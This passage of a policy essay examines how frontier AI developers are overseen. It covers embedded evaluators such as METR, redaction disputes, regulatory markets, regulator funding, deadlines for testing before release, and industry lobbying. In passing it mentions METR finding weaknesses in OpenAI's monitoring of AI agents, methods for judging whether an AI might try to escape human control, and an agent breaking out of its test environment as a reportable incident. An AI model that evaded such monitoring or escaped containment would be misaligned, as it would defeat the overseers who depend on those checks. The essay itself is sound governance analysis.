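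On 15 October Anthropic announced a second arrangement, with METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as another evaluator. The update states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic had already signed the White House accord, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

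METR meets the financial part of that test better than Accenture does. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees, but it accepts large amounts of free use of AI companies' models. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, which should let it survive a dispute with any developer. However, its present work depends on access that only the developers can give.

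### What METR may publish

Anthropic's terms for METR have changed within months. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic no longer has a veto, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). It can still remove confidential information.

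METR used its freedom almost at once. In August, Anthropic had written in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the factor was above two. One of the company's own indicators gave a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference between the two versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider who had not seen the private report could not have told the public this.

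Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff studied unreleased models' test scores and Anthropic's internal measurements of training, and interviewed researchers. Most of the staff concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and which conclusions depended on it.

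Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to keep the details from rivals, since publishing them on this subject could even speed up the race, but it doesn't justify keeping them from a public authority. A regulator could read the full version and rule on any redaction METR disputes. Redactions could also lapse after a year unless the developer shows that the information is still sensitive, because a training method that gave a company its lead may be common knowledge a year later.

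In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that anyone is ready to audit this kind of risk. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This objection is persuasive against asking auditors for an overall verdict that a model is safe. It is much weaker against asking them to check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported an incident or kept to a limit on computing power. A statute could begin with those checks and require evaluators to publish their reasoning on the harder questions, so that other researchers can challenge it.

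### Is METR independent enough?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its employees had strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shared a research centre with some developers' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

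In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) makes a wider complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published an open letter on embedded evaluation. He traces money from wealthy investors in AI companies through charities to several of the evaluators, and staff who have moved between all three. He asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the organisations that inspect oil companies. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning of a conflict, and Bak-Coleman thinks that may be true here.

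Neither critic shows that a social tie or a donor changed a finding, and METR's November review is some evidence that it will contradict Anthropic in public. The more serious problem is that METR depends on developers for access and for permission to disclose what it learns. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers let it study their best internal models and approved which non-public information it could disclose. This dependence gives METR a reason to avoid confrontation. The New York Fed's examiners also had a reason to avoid it, even though the banks could not refuse to admit them.

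Gyges is right that evaluators lack authority, and more donations would not give it to them. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR could complain but could not regain access. A statute could forbid a developer to remove an evaluator without the regulator's consent. It could also bar evaluators from judging a company where they recently worked or where a partner or close friend works. That second rule would disqualify many experts at first, because the field is small and many of them know each other.

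### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had also promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. On 9 October it announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

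The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers disclosed and what they were allowed to disclose. Developers need rules on confidential information, and an employee can break them while meaning well, but a company could also use those rules to limit what evaluators learn. OpenAI did not cut METR off. On 22 October METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents. A METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found them in three weeks of testing.

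The dispute matters for the design of embedded evaluation, whatever the facts, because evaluators learn a great deal from conversations with staff, and staff will say less if they cannot tell which conversations might get them fired. California's 2025 AI safety law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to a manager with the power to act. It does not cover reports to private evaluators, though legislators could add accredited ones. Until they do, the agreement between a developer and its evaluator should name the subjects any employee may discuss freely, and an outside arbitrator should hear the case before the company dismisses someone for what they told the evaluator.

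### Overseers that compete for clients

Embedded evaluators depend on invitations. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, proposed a system in which developers would have to accept oversight but could choose who provides it. Jack Clark then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, so one of the idea's two inventors belongs to a company it would regulate. The system would work in five steps:

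1. The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. Private overseers apply for a licence by showing that their methods can achieve those results.
3. The law requires every developer to hire a licensed overseer and follow its rules.
4. Overseers compete for clients with cheaper or better methods.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licences of overseers that fall short.

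Clark and Hadfield give the example of a commercial drone. An attacker can fool its AI, for instance by altering an image so that the drone misreads it, and a legislature would struggle to write rules against each new trick. Under Clark and Hadfield's system, the legislature could set an acceptable failure rate and leave overseers to find the best defences. If one overseer's clients lost fewer drones at lower cost, other operators would switch to it.

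In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) present this as an answer to two problems. Legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn general aims into detailed requirements, and an industry that writes the requirements itself makes choices that belong to the public. In their system, elected governments would choose the aims and private overseers with specialist knowledge would work out the methods. These overseers could also pay higher salaries than a civil service can, which would ease the shortage of experts. The government would still need enough expertise to judge the overseers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What are regulatory markets?* (2020) quotes Hadfield and Clark's demand for a public procedure for "regulating the regulator".

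### Would developers choose the most lenient overseer?

The danger is that developers would hire whichever overseer asked least of them, as the plants in Gujarat did. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found this pattern in about 28 million vehicle emissions tests by private garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and drivers whose cars had failed were more likely to go elsewhere for the next test. The state had licensed these garages, so licensing alone does not prevent the problem.

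Hadfield and Clark reply that an overseer would lose its licence if its clients did badly. Whether this works depends on what the licence is worth and how likely the government is to catch a lenient overseer. Suppose a strict overseer earns 8 a year and a lenient one earns 20, because it attracts more clients. If the government catches a lenient overseer, it withdraws the licence, and the overseer loses the 80 it could have earned by being strict over the next ten years. A year of leniency earns an extra 12, so it is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 12/80, or 15%. For an overseer that expects to leave the business in two years, the licence is worth only 16, so the chance would have to be above 75%.

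A government that looks only at results can easily reach 15% for drones, which crash often enough to reveal a bad overseer. Catastrophes are too rare for this. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing one each year under a strict overseer and a 3% chance under a lenient one. Its chance of a clean record after ten years is 90% under the strict overseer and 74% under the lenient one. The government would learn very little from a decade of results, and the damage would already be done by the time it learned more.

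When disasters are rare, the government has to judge overseers by how well they test models. It could send its own team, or a rival overseer, to repeat a random sample of tests, as the independent agencies did in Gujarat. It could also plant known flaws in a model and see which overseers find them. Overseers caught passing a bad model would lose their licence before anyone was hurt.

The small number of frontier developers is a separate weakness that is harder to fix. If five developers share three overseers, each overseer has one or two clients, and losing one would cost it half or all of its income. A developer could therefore press for leniency by threatening to leave, without asking for it. The statute should require a developer that wants to switch overseers to give the regulator its reasons, hand its full file to the new overseer and wait until any open investigation has ended. A legislature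 willing to impose these limits might as well let the regulator assign overseers. Overseers would then no longer compete for clients, but they could still compete for the licence, and the regulator could give more work to those whose tests found the most planted flaws.

Competition for clients makes more sense among the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models. They are numerous enough that no single client is indispensable, and many of the harms they might cause, such as wrong medical advice, are frequent enough to measure. In April 2024 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute brought together 33 experts to work out how to put the idea into practice, as it reported in *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*

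### Verification bills in California

California legislators have tried more than once to require independent audits of AI developers. In 2024 they passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. A 2025 draft of its successor, Senate Bill 53, required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill, which Newsom signed. The law requires the developers it covers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it doesn't require an auditor to confirm what they write.

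A third proposal, Senate Bill 813, came closest to a regulatory market. It would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over harm. The legislature ended its 2025 session without passing it. Supporters of such bills now usually call the private bodies independent verification organisations.

Under Senate Bill 813, unlike Hadfield and Clark's plan, certification was voluntary and the reward was a legal shield. A developer with good lawyers would look for the certificate that gave it the most protection for the least work, and an injured customer would then have to overcome that certificate in court. A state does not need to offer a shield if it makes verification compulsory. If it does offer one, it should withhold it from a developer that chose its own verifier or hid a relevant fact.

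Outside checking may have better prospects than this record suggests, because a leading developer now asks for it. The five principles for federal legislation that Amodei proposed in November 2026 included testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. His support leaves open who should select and pay the evaluators, the question on which a developer's interest and the public's are most likely to differ.

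### A common fund and a power to delay

The simplest way to keep a developer from buying leniency is to charge all frontier developers a compulsory levy and have the regulator spend it on evaluators it chooses. If five developers each paid $200 million a year, the annual rate at which Anthropic expects to invest, the fund would receive $1 billion a year, about seven times the rate at which METR was raising money in 2026. The statute should fix the levy for several years at a time so that developers cannot lobby to cut it after an unwelcome report.

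The regulator would place a team in each developer and move the team's members elsewhere after two years. It would also pay a different organisation to repeat some of the team's tests. Both groups would send their full findings to the regulator on the day the developer received them. The developer could point out errors and ask the regulator to remove secrets from the public version, but it could not negotiate the conclusions.

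Someone must also be able to act on a bad result before the model is released. A permanent veto for evaluators would give a private organisation the kind of power that brokers are challenging in FINRA's case. A temporary hold would be easier to defend. If a model failed a required test, the evaluators could delay its release, or its use inside the company, for 14 days. The regulator would have to confirm or lift the hold within that time, and the developer could appeal to a court. If the regulator did nothing, the hold would lapse, which protects developers from indefinite delay. The arrangement would therefore depend on the regulator having enough staff, and being willing, to decide within two weeks.

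## Protecting the regulator from the firms it regulates

A regulator with two weeks to confirm or lift a hold on a model needs people who understand the test results and money to pay them. It also needs protection from companies and politicians who want a different decision. Legislators often write a regulator's duties first and leave the rest to later budgets. Developers that dislike the rules then gain from every vacancy and missed deadline, even if they did nothing to cause them.

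### Who pays for the regulator

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which tests frontier models for the US government, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes a federal loan that raises the centre's funding for 2026 to about $15 million, and puts the British institute's budget at almost six times that amount. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. Anthropic alone expects to spend at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, at least 20 times the US centre's regular funding.

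Officials and legislators have proposed increasing the centre's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) describes a plan to raise it from $11 million to $28 million in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. A House bill would authorise $20 million, the most that House budget rules allowed. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The think tank IFP considers $15 million too little even for the work the Trump administration has already given the centre.

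If taxes fund the regulator, legislators can cut its budget whenever developers complain. The alternative is to charge the industry, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done since 1992. In 1991, the FDA took an average of 33 months to review a new drug. Congress let it charge drug companies substantial fees in return for faster decisions. According to Harvard News Office (2008), the agency had to decide 90% of applications within 12 months or risk losing funding. The deadline was later shortened to ten months, or six for priority drugs. By 2001, the average review time was down to 19 months, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, so patients got new medicines much sooner. By 2008, fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency spent on reviewing new drugs.

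The arrangement also gives companies a say in how the agency works. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. An AI regulator could avoid these negotiations with a permanent levy set by a formula in the statute. A fee for each test would be worse because the regulator's income would then depend on how many models developers released.

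A permanent levy makes it harder for legislators to discipline a badly run agency by cutting its budget. It also ties the agency's income to a handful of companies, one of which might fail or move abroad. Regular audits would help with the first problem, and a reserve worth a year's spending would help with the second.

### What deadlines did to drug reviews

In a 2008 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved just before one of its deadlines with other drugs it approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if the FDA later required a black-box warning, its strongest kind, or if the drug left the market. By their first count, 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others.

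The FDA could not reproduce these figures. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* quotes FDA official Douglas Throckmorton as saying that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Carpenter admitted that he and his co-authors had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures: 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline, compared with 5% of the other 226. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result.

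A larger analysis by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems later. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this analysis contained data errors and ignored other plausible explanations. When they corrected for both, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but the objection is serious because reviewers may take longest over the most doubtful drugs, which would then have more problems with or without a deadline.

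Evidence from other countries suggests that rushing drug approvals does some harm. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. The drugs approved in these surges caused more hospitalisations and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. Regulators could still be leaving difficult cases until the end of the year, but differences between the drugs are a less likely explanation when the pattern follows each country's holidays. The surges also occur without any formal target, so abolishing deadlines would not remove the pressure to rush.

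Together, these studies moderately support the idea that officials make worse decisions when they rush to meet a deadline. They do not show that the 1992 programme harmed patients overall, because none of them weighs the later safety problems against the benefit of getting good drugs sooner. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argued, in a passage quoted by Psychiatric Times, that the FDA could work just as quickly by relying more on staff and less on deadlines. The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* describes two other remedies from Cohen and colleagues: spreading approvals more evenly over the year and reviewing some rushed drugs again before they go on sale.

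### Releasing a model when the test is late

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that the centre evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but could not block a model. If the centre missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including lack of staff, the developer could release the model "without penalty".

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objected that the testing requirement in OpenAI's proposal would be weakest when the centre was most overloaded. This is the proposal's main flaw. When the FDA misses a deadline, the company still has to wait for approval before it can sell the drug. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer could release its product on time even if the test was late, and the public would bear the consequences.

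Suppose the centre has one team that needs 30 days to test a model, and the law allows 45. If three developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first on day 30, the second on day 60 and the third on day 90. Two of the developers can therefore release on day 45 without a completed test. Simultaneous submissions are likely because developers often time releases to match their rivals'. With two teams, the centre would finish two models by day 30 and the third by day 60, so it would need a single extension of 15 days instead of 45.

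There are reasonable arguments for OpenAI's position. A regulator that could delay a model indefinitely by doing nothing would have a veto that nobody had voted to give it. OpenAI also asked Congress to fund the centre properly and to require evaluations only once the centre had enough expertise. But a developer that can release on time even if the centre does nothing has less reason to support that funding in later years, and a developer that expects a bad result has a reason to oppose the funding.

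Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The law could combine this with a restricted release, in which the developer offers the model only to a small group of approved customers until the test is complete. But safe and useful models would sometimes reach the public weeks late through no fault of their developers. To keep such delays rare, the legislature should provide enough testing teams for the busiest month it expects, although some would be idle in quiet months.

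The centre should also retest a sample of rushed models after release, adapting an idea from Cohen and colleagues. Retesting works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can withdraw it. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore have to wait for a completed test, even if the test is late.

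Amodei prefers a stronger rule, under which the government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Developers would then be unable to ignore the regulator's findings. But officials could also use this power to favour one company over another, so he wants safeguards against political favouritism.

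### Staff who could earn more elsewhere

The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI rather than supervise it. The UK institute had more than 100 technical staff that year, and in July 2026 it had more than three times as many staff in total as the American centre. But Transformer reports that the American centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI.

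Government pay makes technical specialists hard to recruit and keep. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. In 2025 the UK institute advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, and the EU AI Office hires many specialists on temporary contracts at the European Commission's standard rates. In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, a senior safety job, at $555,000 plus shares.

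A legislature could exempt technical posts from the normal pay scale. Fifty specialists at $400,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which is twice the centre's regular funding but a fifth of the $100 million Obernolte has in mind. Other civil servants might resent the difference, and the pay would still not match the shares developers give their staff. Khan points out that the special hiring powers OpenAI proposed would speed up recruitment without closing the pay gap. A Senate bill would extend similar powers until 2035 and set security rules for temporary fellows from outside government, according to congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

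Khan also thinks movement between the centre and developers is close to unavoidable, since few people learn to evaluate frontier models anywhere else. Hiring from developers brings in knowledge the centre could not get otherwise. But a tester who hopes to work for a developer may hesitate to fail its model, and one who has just left a developer may still own its shares. Those shares also create a conflict when testing competitors' models, because a stake in Anthropic could become more valuable if an OpenAI model fails a test. New staff should therefore sell their shares in AI developers or stay out of testing.

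American law already restricts what officials do after they leave government. Former federal employees may never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled personally, and senior ones may not lobby their old agency for at least a year. But these rules mostly restrict contact with the government, so a government tester could fail to find a flaw in a developer's system and join its research team days later. Banking law is stricter. Since 2004, senior examiners assigned to a bank have had to wait a year after leaving the regulator before working for that bank.

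Congress could copy that rule for AI testers and pay them their old salary while they wait. If ten people each earning $200,000 left in a year, this would cost $2 million, a fifth of the centre's current regular funding, so the rule would be hard to afford without a larger budget. The rule would also discourage some good applicants, because a year is a long time away from frontier AI. The ban should therefore cover only developers whose models the tester worked on, leaving the tester free to work for universities, evaluators and other companies.

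### The right to know and to publish

The regulator's staff can judge only what developers show them. Khan recommends that developers file an unredacted version of each safety report with the regulator. These files would attract foreign spies and competitors, so the regulator would need secure computers and staff with security clearances, which are expensive and slow to arrange.

Incident reports need a deadline and a clear definition of what must be reported. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives at immediate risk, and New York gives them 72 hours. Deciding what counts as an incident is harder than setting a deadline. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, and Khan notes that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable attack. An AI law could avoid some of that delay by listing events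 that always count, such as the theft of a model's weights or an agent breaking into a system outside its test environment. A broad list will produce false alarms that use up staff time, but a regulator can narrow the list after a year of reports.

The regulator also needs to be able to publish what it finds. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that the government had ordered the centre to stop publishing its tests of frontier models. The centre was still not publishing them in November. OpenAI's report on its GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The centre may have found flaws that nobody has disclosed, but outsiders cannot tell, including legislators deciding whether to give it more money. A statute could require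 a public summary within 30 days of each test, without details that would help an attacker. The summaries should identify which flaws the developer has already fixed, so that they do not alarm people needlessly.

### Independence from the government of the day

The centre had three heads between April and July 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the director of NIST took over temporarily. In October the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026).

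The centre also had little influence on the year's main decisions. The government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer attributes the export restrictions to a contest between advisers with access to the president, including David Sacks and Treasury Secretary Bessent. Staff at the centre seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the restrictions, but their results apparently had little effect.

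Some people think that working closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money, and the British experience partly supports this view. The UK institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute still helps developers find flaws that they disclose publicly. Access to political leaders is therefore not necessarily harmful, but it becomes dangerous when those leaders can suppress a finding without outsiders knowing.

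Congress used to guard against this by protecting the heads of independent agencies from dismissal, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* it cannot rely on that protection. It could instead require career staff to sign each test result and send it to Congress on the day it reaches the White House, and require any official who overruled a result to publish the reasons. These rules would make it harder for an elected president to correct an agency's mistake, and they could turn minor disagreements into public disputes.

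Congress should also establish the centre in law, so that a president can't abolish it by reorganising a department. In June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to do this (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Money alone is not enough, because the administration that requested an increase for the centre for 2027 had also stopped it from publishing.

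### Lobbying and the 2026 elections

Developers can also influence the legislators who set the regulator's budget and powers. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta spent $5.8 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.9 million, Anthropic $1.01 million and OpenAI $920,000, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Together they spent almost as much in three months as the centre receives in a year. Much of this lobbying, especially Meta's, concerned other subjects, but the quarter's spending was a record for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

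Opposing sides of the AI industry funded campaigns in the 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its largest donors. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has significant backing from Anthropic.

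Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a related group. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic has barred a non-profit linked to Public First from spending its donations on elections. That restriction has limited effect if the donations free other money for campaigns.

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs as of 6 November. Groups that favour stronger safeguards or oppose the industry on populist grounds outspent those that favour light regulation by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, partly because a leading developer sided with the supporters of regulation. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

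The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so opponents of regulation gained little. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' spending had gone to contested general election races. In the largest of those, a Senate race in South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

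Analysts mostly concluded that spending by the AI and cryptocurrency industries had little effect on election results. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in races where the spending could have made a difference, most of it backed losing candidates. She notes that one cryptocurrency network reported backing winners in 86 of 93 races, but it had mostly supported candidates who were already likely to win, and in competitive races it backed only 10 winners out of 18. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided most people's votes, but that the Democratic victory made strong AI legislation much more likely.

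Election results don't fully measure influence. A donation to a safe candidate may buy a meeting later, and legislators may avoid a subject because they fear a well-funded opponent. White argues that cryptocurrency groups got much of their power in Congress from that fear, and that their losses in 2026 have weakened it. Legislators could make this influence easier to trace by requiring developers to publish everything they give to super PACs, trade associations and political non-profits, including gifts they say are not for elections. Some donors would object to the loss of privacy, and companies might give less to groups that do useful research.

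### When rivals lobby together

Antitrust law does little to stop developers from lobbying as a group. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), truckers sued 24 railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would hurt the trucking business. The railroads had disguised the campaign as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit competitors from jointly seeking a law, even if they intend it to harm a rival.

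*United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) extended this protection to lobbying executive officials. Large coal companies and a miners' union had allegedly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to raise the minimum wage for workers at companies that sold coal to a federal power authority, which made it harder for small mines to compete. The resulting Noerr-Pennington doctrine rests on the constitutional right to petition the government and on the government's need to hear from the people it governs.

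As a result, four AI developers may jointly ask Congress to cut the centre's budget or to let them release models when tests are late. But if the same four agree with each other to wait for the tests, customers can sue them.

The contrast has limits. The doctrine protects lobbying for stricter rules as much as lobbying for weaker ones, so developers could jointly ask Congress to make everyone wait. If Congress did so, they would not need an agreement among themselves. Antitrust law also permits many joint efforts to meet a standard, such as developing a common test. And the developers did not lobby as a bloc in 2026, when OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposite sides.

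The protection also has exceptions. The steel companies that packed a meeting of the NFPA could not use it, because the association was a private body. It also did not cover the Washington lawyers' boycott that the Supreme Court condemned in 1990, although the lawyers were free to ask the government for higher fees. Competitors also lose protection if their petition is a sham, meaning that they use a government procedure to obstruct a rival without caring about the outcome. A group of developers that objected to every test of a newcomer's model could fall under this exception, but only if no reasonable person could expect the objections to succeed.

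Courts are less tolerant of false statements in formal proceedings than in political campaigns, and knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is usually a crime. A legislature that can't prohibit joint lobbying can instead require each developer to tell the regulator separately, in a signed statement, how long a safeguard would take to build and what it would cost. Developers could still campaign together against the rule, but an exaggerated estimate would carry legal risk, and the regulator could compare the answers.

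### Indicators to track each year

Legislators usually don't learn that a regulator has become weak until something goes wrong. A short annual report could warn them earlier. The thresholds below are starting points that legislators could adjust after a year or two.

| Indicator | What to count | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tests completed before release | Models with full results on release day, as a share of all models that needed a test | Below 95% |
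| Rushed results | Share of results signed in the last few days before the deadline | A rising share, or more flaws in these models when someone tests them again |
| Vacancies | Empty technical posts, and days without a permanent head | More than 10% of posts, or more than 90 days |
| Departures to developers | Staff who leave for a developer, and whether they had tested its models | Several departures from one team |
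| Incident reporting | Time from an incident to its discovery, and from discovery to the report | Outsiders often find incidents first |
| Publication | Days from the end of a test to a public summary | Any test without a summary after 30 days |
| Dependence on one payer | Largest developer's share of the regulator's income | More than a third |
| Overruled findings | Results that officials outside the agency changed or withheld | Any without published reasons |

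The American centre would have set off at least two of these warnings in November 2026, because it had been without a permanent head for more than three months and had stopped publishing its results.

Officials can improve some of these numbers without doing better work. A centre can complete more tests before release by making them shorter, and can reduce vacancies by abolishing the empty posts. Congress's audit office, GAO, should therefore compile the report and pay outside experts to repeat a few tests each year. When measured by the time from incident to report, a developer that investigates thoroughly may look slower than one that doesn't, because it may discover old incidents. Reporting the time from incident to discovery separately from the time from discovery to report avoids punishing developers for investigating.

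The report would have more effect if a bad result automatically triggered a response. If the share of tests completed on time fell below 95% for a year, the levy on developers could rise by a fixed percentage to pay for another testing team. Because a backlog would then cost developers money instead of benefiting them, they would have a reason to want a regulator that can keep up with them.

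## Keeping entry open and dealing with developers abroad

Much of the cost of tests, audits and reports is the same whatever the developer's size, so a rule that a large company can easily afford to follow can put a small one out of business. A developer in another country may be able to avoid the rule altogether.

### How a rule can raise rivals' costs

Suppose a law requires every developer to spend $10 million a year on testing and reporting. That is 0.1% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, and 20% for one with revenue of $50 million. If both made a 15% profit before the law, the large developer's profit falls from $1.5 billion to $1.49 billion. The small one goes from a $7.5 million profit to a $2.5 million loss, and eventually closes.

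The large developer could profit from the law. If it wins half the customers of each small developer that closes, it gains $25 million in revenue and $3.75 million in profit from each closure. Three closures would bring it $11.25 million in profit a year, more than the law costs it.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out the general theory. A company can profit immediately from raising its competitors' costs, even if they stay in business, whereas a company that sells below cost to ruin them loses money at once and may never recover it. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing. Another is the coal industry's wage agreement in the *Pennington* case, where higher wages hurt small, labour-intensive mines more than large, mechanised ones.

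In their model, a dominant company sets the price and small competitors produce until the cost of one more unit, their marginal cost, equals that price. If their marginal cost rises, they produce less and the price goes up. The dominant company gains if

ΔAC < ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)).

Here ΔAC is the increase in the dominant company's average cost, ΔMC is the increase in the small companies' marginal cost, and σ is the dominant company's market share. The elasticities ε and εₛ measure how strongly customers and the small companies respond to the price. With a market share of 60%, ε = 1 and εₛ = 2, the right-hand side is ΔMC divided by 2.25. A rule that adds $9 to the small companies' marginal cost then raises the price by $4, and the dominant company gains if the rule adds less than $4 to its own average cost.

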